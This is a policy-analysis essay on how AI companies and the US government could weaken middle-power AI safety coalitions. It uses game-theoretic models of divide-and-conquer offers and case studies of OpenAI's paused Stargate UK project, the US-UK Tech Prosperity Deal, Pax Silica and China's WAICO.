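A penalty of 3 for signing raises the payment each member needs by the same amount. If B has signed, A gets 10 by refusing and its payment minus 3 by signing, so it needs more than 13. Two such offers cost about 26. This holds only if A still pays the penalty after the coalition has collapsed. If nobody is left to collect it, A owes nothing when its choice decides whether the coalition survives, and the two offers again cost about 20. Members could avoid this by paying deposits in advance. Climate clubs would make staying out expensive in another way, by having members charge tariffs on outsiders.

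If three members are enough, the company has to win over three of the five. A member whose two fellow targets have both signed is pivotal and will sign only for more than 10, so the company must make three offers at that level, about 30 in all. Boone and colleagues cite an experiment by Smith that gives this some support, since exclusion was more likely when the seller needed fewer signatures. However, a low threshold also lets two members defect without losing anything, and it does not suit every commitment. Three countries can usefully share incident reports, but they may be too small a market to get a supplier to change its product.

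Under the consent rule, the company can no longer choose which members to pay. Any member can protect its 10 by vetoing a deal that would end the coalition, so the company must offer each of the five more than 10, or just over 50 in total. It would do so only if ending the coalition were worth more to it than the coalition is worth to the members. Some customs unions have a similar rule for trade agreements. The rule's weakness is that a member with a veto can hold out for far more than its loss, or block a harmless deal to extract a favour. Rasmusen and colleagues mention the same danger in their model, where customers whose signatures are crucial could demand the monopolist's entire profit if they were free to bargain.

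If the company had to offer every member the same terms, guaranteeing the coalition's collapse would again cost about 50, because the company could not offer 10.1 to A and B without offering it to all five. Small equal offers could still bring the coalition down if every member expected the others to sign. According to Segal (2003), *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, the effect of banning unequal offers generally depends on whether each party becomes more or less eager to sign as others sign.

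### Would a company want the coalition to fail?

The example assumes a motive the company may not have. OpenAI's published agreements with governments look like attempts to win customers, sites and investment. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) made a similar caveat about their own theory in *Naked Exclusion*, part of a later exchange with Segal and Whinston. They wrote that exclusive contracts often serve legitimate business purposes, that the leading US Supreme Court cases on such contracts do not fit the theory, and that the theory still needed testing.

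A company that only wants customers is much less dangerous to the coalition. Suppose it offers each government early access to a new model, worth 4 to that government, and early access happens to break the common testing rule. A accepts, since the coalition survives without it. Each of the remaining four would lose 10 to gain 4, so they refuse. The company would have to add more than 6 to win another of them, and it stops unless the sale is worth that much. The coalition shrinks to four members and keeps working. The remaining risk is that a government that thinks two others are about to accept will also take the 4, because it expects the coalition to fail either way.

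Companies might prefer the coalition to succeed, because one common test is cheaper to pass than five national ones. A developer that already tests carefully would also gain if its less careful rivals had to do the same. Companies would most plausibly want to break the coalition if its rules threatened something very valuable, such as the launch date of a frontier model or permission for a large training run. Even then, several companies would benefit from the coalition's end, and each would rather have a competitor pay to bring it about. A company's home government could solve that problem by making the offers itself, and it may have its own aims.

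### Can the company coordinate its offers?

A company that runs one programme for many countries, as OpenAI does, knows what it has offered each government, while each government may know only its own terms. This gives the company some control over the order of negotiations, and in theory that order matters a great deal.

Suppose ending the coalition is worth 25 to the company, which needs two of the five members to sign and approaches them publicly, one by one. If A, B and C all refused, the company would still gain by paying D and E just over 10 each. C can work out that its refusal would not save the coalition, so it accepts a token payment. The company then needs only one more member, and the next one also accepts very little because it knows the company could sign someone after it. The same reasoning applies to A and B, who are approached first. Both sign for almost nothing because they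 know the company would pay later members if they refused, so the company never has to make those larger payments.

In a larger example from Rasmusen and colleagues, a monopolist needs to sign 90 of 100 customers, each of whom loses 14 under monopoly. Compensating all 90 would cost 1,260, more than the monopolist's total profit of 1,000. But if it had already spent 980 to sign 70 customers, it would pay another 280 to sign the last 20, because that would secure a further 300 in profit from the 30 customers who had not yet signed. Customers who foresee this have no reason to hold out, so the monopolist can sign everyone without paying anything.

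Real people hold out for more than theory predicts. In 2010, Boone and colleagues tested sequential offers with 198 students in Copenhagen, who played the two-buyer game 20 times. In theory, sellers who approached buyers one at a time would always exclude the rival, at a cost of no more than 1. They did exclude the rival more often than sellers who made simultaneous offers, but they had to pay substantial sums, and buyers became more willing to sign as the payment rose. A government, which has to defend its deal in parliament, would probably also reject a token offer, though a classroom game can't show what it would accept.

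Governments also talk to one another far more than a monopolist's customers do. Rasmusen and colleagues thought exclusion unlikely where customers can communicate easily. The experiments in Landeo and Spier's *Naked Exclusion* (2008) only partly support this. When the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, non-binding talk between buyers reduced exclusion and led to better terms. When the seller could treat buyers differently, communication between them led it to use divide-and-conquer offers more often, and exclusion rose. Regular meetings between ministers would therefore help most against a company that offered everyone similar terms.

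The evidence on secret offers is mixed. Landeo and Spier found that secrecy made profitable exclusion harder. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2016), in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers*, similarly show in theory that divide-and-conquer fails if buyers cannot see each other's offers, given certain assumptions about what buyers believe when they receive an unexpected offer. But *Naked Exclusion*, a discussion paper from Tilburg University, reports that unequal offers raised exclusion only when sellers could make them both secretly and in sequence.

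Secrecy seems worse for the five-member coalition than for buyers in a market, because members who defect still share the coalition's benefit. Suppose A and B each receive a secret offer of 0.1, and each assumes that the other four members are holding. Both believe they can defect without losing the benefit, so both sign, and the coalition ends for a total payment of 0.2. If only members received the benefit, these offers would fail, because A and B would each want more than 10 to defect, even if each believed it was the only defector.

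### Repeated dealings and reputation

The example has a single round, but a coalition that lasts for years can respond to a defection. Suppose each member receives 10 every year, and the others shut a defector out from the following year onwards. Let δ be the weight a government gives to next year relative to this year. By defecting, it gives up future benefits that it values today at 10 × δ/(1 − δ). A patient government with δ = 0.9 loses 90 and would refuse any one-off payment below that. A government that expects to lose the next election and has δ = 0.5 loses only 10. The calculation assumes that the other members can withhold the benefit from a defector. It also assumes a one-off payment, and a company that paid every year could match a much larger loss.

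A threat to punish defectors has to be believable. Farrell and Maskin (1989) showed that if punishing a defector hurts the punishers, they may prefer to renegotiate and let it off, which limits how much cooperation the threat can support. For example, shutting Britain out of a testing agreement would deprive the other members of its AI Security Institute's work, so they would be tempted to forgive it, and British ministers would know that. It would be easier to punish a country that only buys AI and contributes little.

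Both parties' reputations can make a side deal less attractive to a government. A government that breaks its word on AI may find its partners warier in trade or defence, but only if they can see what it did, so reputation does more to deter a government from openly breaking a commitment than from quietly weakening it. After OpenAI withdrew from its data-centre projects in Norway and Britain, a careful government would also discount a similar promise. If it puts the chance of delivery at one half, the promised benefit must be worth more than 20 to outweigh a certain gain of 10.

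Repeated negotiation could also bring all the parties into one agreement. In Gomes's model in *Multilateral contracting with externalities*, the parties write and repeatedly renegotiate contracts, and they agree without delay if a contract among all of them is the efficient outcome. Five governments that negotiated computing power and testing terms with a company together would take the harm to each other into account, because all of them would have to accept the result. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, expects small groups of this kind to give middle powers collective bargaining power. Liu focuses mainly on supply chains and does not test whether such a group would hold if a company offered one member a better deal.

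### Unequal members and uncertain benefits

Middle powers contribute very different things. Liu points to the Dutch company ASML, whose machines every maker of advanced chips needs. Suppose A is indispensable, like Britain in a testing agreement, so that the gains vanish if it leaves. With equal shares of 10, the AI company can now end the coalition by paying A alone just over 10, half the earlier price. But A can't excuse its defection as harmless, and the company can't threaten to pay another member to defect instead.

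The members could give A a larger share to keep it loyal, but that leaves less for the others and makes them cheaper to buy. If A received 30 of the 50 and the others 5 each, the company could ignore A and buy two of the others for about 10 in total. The best division gives A about 16.7 and the others about 8.3 each, so that A costs as much to buy as any two of the others. Even then, the company can end the coalition for about 17, compared with 20 when no member is indispensable.

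A real government's estimate of its gain would also be much less certain than the figure of 10. The benefit of a common safety test is an avoided accident, whereas a data centre has a known location and number of jobs. A government that thinks the test has only an even chance of ever mattering would value its gain at 5 and accept a deal worth half as much.

Members may not know how many of them the coalition needs. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes an experiment in which Barrett reproduced this problem with poker chips. Players put chips into a common pot to avert a catastrophe, but they knew only a range for how many chips were needed.

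The same uncertainty lowers the total payment needed to break up the five-member coalition. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be three, four or five members. A first defection lowers the chance of success from certainty to two thirds, a second to one third and a third to zero. Each defector loses a third of the 10 it would gain from success, so it will accept an offer of just over 3.3. Three such offers end the coalition for about 10, compared with about 20 when the threshold is known to be four. The first defector now has to be paid, but no member knows that its own departure will decide the outcome. If members could establish how many participants a rule needs, and said so publicly, breaking up the coalition would cost about twice as much.

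## Investment that depends on the host country's rules: the British case

In the five-member example, each government knew what the company would pay it for signing. An announced investment is less certain, because the company can still delay it and give the host country's rules as the reason. This happened in Britain, where OpenAI announced a data-centre project in September 2025 and paused it the following April, citing energy costs and regulation.

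### How a conditional investment puts pressure on a government

The company first announces a project without committing to build it. Ministers present the project as proof that their policy works, and may promise it a site or faster access to the electricity grid. If the company then postpones the project and names its conditions for going ahead, ministers risk a public failure, while the company may have spent very little.

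Suppose a project is worth V to the country, weakening a particular rule would do harm C, and weakening it would raise the chance that the company builds by p. Before the project is announced, weakening the rule is worthwhile only if pV > C. With V = 100, C = 30 and p = 0.25, the expected gain is 25, so the government keeps the rule. Once ministers have tied their reputation to the project, they also lose L if it fails, so weakening the rule is worthwhile to them if p(V + L) > C. If L is 40, the expected gain rises to 35 and the government weakens the rule, although the project is worth no more to the country than before.

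The pressure disappears if p is close to zero, for instance because expensive electricity would stop the project anyway. The company may also be sincere, since it would be unwise to spend billions before knowing the price of power and the law it will operate under. But a vague complaint about "regulation" can have wider effects than a precise one, because ministers who do not know which rule the company means may hold back on several. A safety coalition could then lose a member's support for common testing even if the company was only unhappy about tax.

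### Safety policy before the deals

Britain was already hesitating over AI law before it signed agreements with OpenAI and the United States. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. Labour won but has not introduced a bill to do this.

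At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, 61 countries signed, including France, Japan and Canada. A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said Britain would only join initiatives that served its national interest. Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data could not tell whether the government objected to the text or was "trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors".

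The refusal came five months before the OpenAI memorandum, so the memorandum can't have caused it, though the hope of American investment might have. The refusal is also weak evidence that Britain was turning against safety. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, criticised the statement for failing to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits and offering no way to hold companies to account.

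Britain was doing more on testing and research than on law. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Britain brought together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, and that an AI assurance industry of over 12,500 people has grown around the AI Security Institute. The institute can test without an AI statute as long as companies keep cooperating voluntarily.

### Two memoranda and £31 billion of pledges

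The UK government's technology department and OpenAI published their *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* on 21 July 2025. Under the memorandum, the two would look for uses of AI in public services and for ways to build infrastructure, which "may include" OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. They might also expand OpenAI's work with the AI Security Institute through a new programme for sharing technical information. The memorandum is voluntary and contains no promise about regulation.

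On the same day, Peter Mandelson, the British ambassador in Washington, wrote to Starmer about President Trump's coming visit to Scotland. He advised Starmer to use the visit to lobby for a technology deal that the two leaders could sign during Trump's state visit later that year, according to *Peter Mandelson advised UK PM to pile praise on Trump, emails show* (Cole, 2026). Earlier in July, in an interview for Bloomberg's *UK-US Tech Union Benefits From Brexit, British Ambassador Says* (2025), he had promoted Britain to American companies as a country outside the EU that could regulate technology in a "friendly way", though also responsibly and safely.

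British ministers had their own reasons to want the deal. The New Statesman (2025) described it as the only part of the trade talks that could advance Labour's programme, while the rest aimed to limit damage.

OpenAI announced Stargate UK on 16 September, with the chipmaker Nvidia and with Nscale, which was also developing the Norwegian site. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) that it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run AI models) in early 2026, and possibly 31,000 over time. The project would use several sites, including Cobalt Park in the north-east of England. It was meant to run OpenAI's models in Britain for users such as public services, banks and security agencies.

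Two days later the British and American governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced a combined £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). These pledges are separate from the text of the deal, the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* (White House), which creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend money.

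In the US-UK deal, the two governments say they intend to work on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", a phrase they do not define. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought the deal could influence how British law develops. A strict licensing regime would be hard to reconcile with the phrase, but a short mandatory test might not be. The governments also promised closer work between the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart on measurement, standards and the abilities of the most advanced models, so the deal supports part of what a safety coalition would need.

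Another clause gave Washington more leverage by having the memorandum take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the two countries' wider trade agreement. A dispute over food or taxes could therefore hold up cooperation on AI, even if neither side had complaints about AI policy.

### The pause in April 2026

On 9 April 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was pausing Stargate UK. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), it said the project would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The company gave no date. The British government called the decision disappointing and said it was still talking to OpenAI.

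OpenAI probably lost little by pausing. It had promised only to explore renting the chips, and it had never published a figure for its investment. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found no planning applications or construction under way for new data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park. The government had more at stake, because it had promoted the project as a sign of investors' confidence and OpenAI had unveiled it during the state visit.

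The complaint about energy is easy to verify. Industrial electricity costs more than four times as much in Britain as in the United States, Norway or Sweden, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). A 100 MW data centre running at full power uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, so each extra £50 per megawatt-hour adds about £44 million to its annual bill. Getting a grid connection takes three to eight years, while a data centre takes at most about two years to build. The queue for connections grew from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025.

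OpenAI did not name a regulation in its public statement. Reports at the time pointed to copyright, and none linked the pause to a safety rule. The government had favoured letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Most respondents to its consultation rejected the plan, and musicians including Elton John and Dua Lipa campaigned against it. Google and OpenAI also opposed it, according to *Labour’s open door to big tech leaves critics crying foul*, a Guardian article archived by News Sniffer. In late March 2026 the government adopted an interim position under which developers still needed permission to train AI on copyrighted works. OpenAI announced its pause about two weeks later.

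Copyright is a slightly odd reason to halt this project, because OpenAI had described Stargate UK as a place to run its models and the disputed rules are mainly about training them. In the best-known British case, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of an image generator because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. A data centre that only ran models trained in America would probably carry less copyright risk than one that trained models, though OpenAI may have wanted the option of doing both.

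The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones called the regulatory explanation for the pause "laughable", because other European countries have similar copyright problems. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, thought the concerns about copyright and energy were real but probably not the only reasons. OpenAI was approaching a stock-market listing, which gave it reason to limit its risks, and McCluggage suggested that the pause might also be a way to press the government for clearer support. According to Knobloch's *High energy costs and regulations*, OpenAI still wanted to keep negotiating with the British government.

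OpenAI's talks over Stargate Norway also ended without an agreement that April, which supports the financial explanation. Electricity in Norway costs less than a quarter of the British price, so neither high power prices nor British copyright law can explain that outcome. OpenAI was cutting its infrastructure plans by more than half and would have had to drop some projects regardless of where they were.

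Nscale's planned data centre in Essex was still at an early stage of construction in April, according to Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment*. Microsoft, the intended tenant, withdrew in October, and by then the site's grid power had been delayed to the 2030s (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*).

In the earlier calculation, p was probably small. If OpenAI was short of money, or British electricity was too expensive, a more generous copyright law would not have brought the chips to Cobalt Park.

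### Trade talks, the digital tax and online safety

The Tech Prosperity Deal between the two governments had run into trouble before OpenAI's pause. Kirkwood writes that it stalled almost immediately over Britain's online safety rules, its Digital Services Tax and its limits on American farm products. Talks on technology resumed in February 2026, but the disputes over tax and online safety were still unresolved as of October.

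The tax takes 2 per cent of the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users. It applies only to companies with more than £500 million of such revenue worldwide and £25 million from Britain, so American firms pay much of it. In August 2026 the Trump administration warned that its threat of 100 per cent tariffs was "not a bluff". Britain then signalled that it was willing to reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). According to a Politico report that Kirkwood cites, the government would replace the tax once an international solution existed rather than simply scrap it.

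The link between pressure and policy is much clearer here than in the Stargate case. Washington named the rule, stated the penalty, and got Britain to soften its position within weeks. However, the pressure came from a government threatening tariffs, and no company needed to withhold an investment. American negotiators have used similar methods on countries with no Stargate project. CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* describes how they put clauses against digital regulation into trade agreements with Malaysia, Indonesia, Argentina and others.

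Washington could treat a safety coalition's common test as it has treated the tax and the online safety rules if the test mainly affected American companies, even though neither of those measures deals with testing frontier models.

### International principles before a British AI bill

The government's programme for 2026, which the King read to Parliament in May, contained no AI bill. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes had argued after the Stargate pause that investors needed the clarity of a single AI law. When members of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation on 16 July, a minister pointed instead to the AI Security Institute and to a planned "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

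Four days later Andy Burnham became prime minister. Before taking office, he had suggested stronger enforcement and an end to "tech boosterism". British diplomats were meanwhile assuring Trump officials that Burnham would not target American technology firms, PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reported. Once in office, Burnham broke up the technology department, which had signed the OpenAI memorandum, and promoted Kanishka Narayan, who attends cabinet as AI minister, according to Tech Policy Press' *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*.

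At the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the power and data centres to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human abilities. He also said that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) replied that he was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed works can lead to a civil lawsuit, but a developer with licences may train freely.

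So the minister was using the copyright rules that OpenAI disliked as a reason not to pass a safety law. Those rules are a poor substitute for a safety law because a model trained lawfully on licensed text could be just as dangerous as one trained on copied text, and British copyright law does not make anyone test a model built abroad.

Prime Minister Burnham moved faster internationally. At the United Nations in September, he promised global AI principles through Britain's G20 presidency and announced an AI defence partnership with the United States. Hours earlier, Trump had rejected any global scheme to control AI, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). The Manchester Compact followed in November.

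In October the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies based anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). If Parliament passes the clause, Britain could have a legal basis for tests that now depend on companies' consent.

In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, explained Britain's lack of an AI law by telling the BBC that such a law could cut the country off from the newest models and was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). That is an argument for a coalition, since a company would find it harder to withhold a model from ten countries than from one. It also shows that Britain might be reluctant to apply a common rule before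 the others did.

### Did the deals soften British safety policy?

Energy prices, delays at Nscale and OpenAI's finances may explain OpenAI's pause, but they do little to explain why British ministers postponed an AI law.

Several facts fit the suspicion that company deals delayed the AI bill. The government courted American investment while the promised bill did not appear, and it signed a text in favour of "pro-innovation" policy. Starmer's business adviser, Varun Chandra, also held 16 private meetings with six large American technology firms between October 2024 and October 2025, on subjects including AI regulation and data-centre approvals, according to Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks*. OpenAI was not one of the six. The meetings gave the companies an opportunity to influence policy, but they do not show that the companies used it to delay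 the bill.

The order of events counts against the suspicion. Labour had gone a year without a bill when it signed the OpenAI memorandum. It chose the restrictive position on copyright while Stargate UK was still pending. Six months after the pause, Narayan still described that position as a barrier to training, so if OpenAI meant the pause to change the copyright rules, it had not worked by then. The government also kept the AI Security Institute and proposed new testing powers in October 2026, well after the investment pledges.

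Growth policy explains the delay at least as well. Starmer's government wanted data centres and light regulation for economic growth, and probably would have wanted them even if OpenAI had never offered a project. American pressure is a plausible second cause, but its clearest effect so far is on the digital tax.

Reynolds's remark is the most direct evidence that dependence on AI companies is holding back a law. But it concerns access to models, which Britain would want even if no one built a data centre in the north-east. The deals therefore probably had little effect on British safety law, and dependence on American technology in general probably had more. This is uncertain, because a government leaves less evidence when it quietly drops a bill than when it amends one in public.

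### Documents that could settle the question

| Document | What would point to the deals | What would point elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' advice on the timing of the AI bill | A recommendation to wait so as not to lose a particular investment | Concerns about growth, parliamentary time or the bill's content |
| Drafts and notes from the Tech Prosperity Deal talks | A request to postpone the bill in return for company pledges | No request about AI law, or one backed only by tariffs |
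| Letters between OpenAI and the technology department | Safety rules among OpenAI's conditions | Only copyright, electricity and grid access |
| OpenAI's internal investment papers | A forecast that changes with British law | Spending cuts or power prices that rule out the site anyway |
| Full notes of Chandra's meetings | Data-centre plans that companies tied to AI rules | Separate discussions of the two subjects |

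Officials' advice on the bill matters most, especially the versions written before July 2025. If officials were already recommending delay by then, the later agreements could at most have reinforced a decision ministers had made for other reasons.

Some papers on the technology deal became public through a separate scandal. Starmer dismissed Mandelson in September 2025 over his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and in February 2026 the House of Commons demanded the documents on his appointment as ambassador. The government has released three batches, including the UK government's *Update on the Government response to the Humble Address motion* (2026) in June and 85 pages in November that contained the letter about Trump's visit. At the request of the police, it withheld some material, including internal correspondence with Mandelson and papers on conflicts of interest, according to Parallel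 Parliament's *Lord Mandelson Humble Address* (2026).

The campaign group Foxglove calls for further disclosure in its statement *UK Government must disclose Mandelson's role in UK-US tech deal* (2026). Mandelson held shares in the lobbying firm Global Counsel until February 2026, and the firm had listed OpenAI as a client for July to September 2024. That listing does not show that Mandelson acted for OpenAI while he was ambassador. The Commons asked for papers about Mandelson's appointment as ambassador, so the advice on the AI bill may stay secret even if the police allow the government to publish the remaining papers.

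## Government agreements that attach policy and membership conditions

In the British case, the clearest pressure on policy came from the US government. A company's home government controls export licences, tariffs and public money, so it can ask for things that the company's own contract leaves out. Chile's memorandum with OpenAI, for example, leaves the country free to join any international body. But Chile had already joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and by August American officials had drafted a letter that would stop Pax Silica's members from joining rival groups.

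### How a home government adds terms

If OpenAI threatened to leave a country over a testing rule, the country could turn to Google, Microsoft or Anthropic. A US government threat to refuse export licences over the same rule would be much harder to escape, because the country could lose all its American suppliers of advanced chips at once. The company may have no say in the government's threat.

Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Firebird, an American developer, now plans a $10 billion data centre there with 100,000 chips, but its contract can't guarantee that Washington will allow the chips to be exported.

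Public money has provided less leverage so far. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a first call for projects from the Pax Fund, which expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million each. Even at the maximum, the awards would total $150 million, much less than the Kazakh project alone.

Some hosts offer terms before anyone demands them. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports that in February 2026 the Emirati company G42 proposed a system that would continuously show where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 designed it to meet American compliance demands. A safety coalition that wanted to limit large training runs would need much the same information, but under this plan it would have to ask G42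 or the US government for it.

The conditions that matter most for a coalition concern a member's regulation and its freedom to join other groups.

| Condition | Example | Legal force | What it could make harder for a coalition member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about regulation | AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | None | Supporting a strict common test |
| Exclusivity | Draft letter on Pax Silica, August 2026 | None; an internal draft | Belonging to a second group |
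| Duty to consult | US–Malaysia trade agreement, October 2025 | Binding only once in force | Concluding a digital agreement before Washington can react |

### The "pro-growth" clause

At the State Department's second Pax Silica summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, the United States and 34 other governments signed a short text on AI policy that is separate from the Pax Silica declaration. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the wording in *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Under the heading "Promoting Pro-innovation Regulation", the signatories support policies that advance innovation and promote investment, and they "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" so that companies and citizens can "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems".

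The signatories use noncommittal verbs throughout: "express our desire", "plan", "seek", "endeavor", "intend" and "aspire". They use "will" only to promise to "explore" exporting AI technology together. The text sets no deadline or penalty and names no body to check compliance. The signatories also do not mention China or ask anyone to stay out of another group.

The statement contains neither "safety" nor "risk". The closest phrase is "secure and trusted", which in American usage often refers to keeping Chinese suppliers out and protecting technology from theft. A government could still argue that a common safety test makes AI more trustworthy and therefore fits the statement. Incident reporting would be about as easy to defend. A cap on large training runs would be much harder to describe as pro-growth, though middle powers were unlikely to adopt one anyway.

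Japan is the most important known signatory for a middle-power coalition. The Japanese foreign ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026) describes the statement as affirming a shared understanding on innovation and cooperation. The UAE and Qatar also signed, as did Bahrain, which had not joined Pax Silica. South Africa did not sign, according to TechCentral. Some of the governments that signed may have seen the statement as an easy way to stay on good terms with Washington.

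MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) made the declaration sound firmer than it is, summarising it as one in which nations "commit to pro-growth policies over strict regulations". The declaration never mentions strict regulation, and the only commitment it records is to "the principles of trusted partnership and technological progress". But a minister who proposed a demanding test would probably still have to answer MLex's summary, because opponents would quote it.

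### The draft letter on exclusivity

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the statement's signatories. In the version of the story carried by The Jerusalem Post, the draft described signing the Pax Silica declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment" and ruled out belonging to "duplicative" groups at the same time. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the point was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

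The letter was an undated draft, and the State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The report is good evidence of what some officials wanted in August, but not of a rule that any government had to follow.

Kazakhstan had prompted the draft by joining both sides within a month. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in late June, and on 16 July the country became a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai. According to RUSI, President Tokayev sat next to Xi Jinping at the Shanghai conference and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General.

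The leaked threat did not stop Kazakhstan from working with China on AI. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) recounts that four days after the Reuters report, Kazakhstan's academy of sciences agreed with its Chinese counterpart to develop an AI platform for research. Neighbouring Uzbekistan, which had signed the WAICO agreement, was more outspoken. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said in Tashkent that American companies had the most advanced chips and models, that Chinese open-source models were much cheaper, and that his country wanted both.

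As of 22 October, Kazakhstan was still the only country in both groups. It had faced no visible penalty, and its American projects were going ahead. The Kazakh telephone company had signed an initial agreement with Firebird's local arm on 2 October to build a data centre, and the AI minister planned to open 186 MW of capacity in 2027. Kazakhstan may be a special case, since the United States wants its critical minerals and had just presented it as the first Central Asian member of Pax Silica.

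An unsent letter might fail to deter Kazakhstan and still deter countries that value American access more. Joining another group is worthwhile if the value of membership is greater than the value of American access multiplied by the chance of losing that access by joining. If a government values American access at 100 and membership at 10, it will stay in the other group as long as it puts the risk below 10 per cent. Kazakhstan may reasonably think the risk is lower than that. A country that relied on American chips for its hospitals and army might value access at 500, and then a risk of just over 2 per cent would be enough to keep it out.

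The quoted parts of the draft do not define "duplicative", so American officials could decide case by case whether the term covers a safety coalition. Germany is an obvious test case because it joined Pax Silica in June, four months after launching a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Canada, which is not a Pax Silica member. An alliance that mostly supports industry and research might cause no conflict. If Germany and Canada added common rules for admitting American models, Washington could more easily object that the rules clashed with its expectations.

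Pax Silica covers more than its name suggests, which would help Washington's case. The Carnegie Endowment counted seven mentions of artificial intelligence in the declaration and one of semiconductors, and describes the initiative as the front end of an effort to promote American AI technology. A group that sets terms for using that technology is more relevant to Pax Silica than it would be to an ordinary agreement on chip supplies.

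Members could lower q by acting together. Washington would lose little by excluding one small country from an initiative meant to secure chip supplies. But if Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all joined the same safety coalition, excluding them would remove some of the world's most important makers of chips and chipmaking machines. Each government would still have to trust the others to hold firm, as in the five-member example.

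### What WAICO asks of its members

China's organisation seems to require less of its members in practice, although it looks stricter because it rests on a treaty that governments must ratify. Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), relaying Chinese state television, reported that membership does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place unnecessary limits on its AI development. A Kazakh official could therefore accept the Chinese terms and still sign with Firebird, while the American draft would have made the two memberships incompatible.

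According to the same announcement, the organisation's priority is to help developing countries build AI capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It would also match countries that need technology with countries that can supply it, promote open-source development, and support the United Nations' role in governing AI. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the organisation's general aim as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims do not include a duty to test a model before release or to report a failure.

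Training and matching could still make members dependent on Chinese suppliers, much as OpenAI's training might in Chile, without their having promised anything.

WAICO could also come to demand more of its members. Its Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) suggests that WAICO might produce binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. If it did, the voting rules would matter a great deal to a government that also belonged to a safety coalition, because the two groups could give it conflicting instructions.

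WAICO is still taking shape. On 6 November 2026, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). No government had ratified it when American officials drafted their letter, so the membership they objected to did not yet bind anyone. 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, quote a foreign ministry spokesperson who put the number of founding members at 38, up from 29 in July. Vietnam, Brunei and Iran were among those that signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

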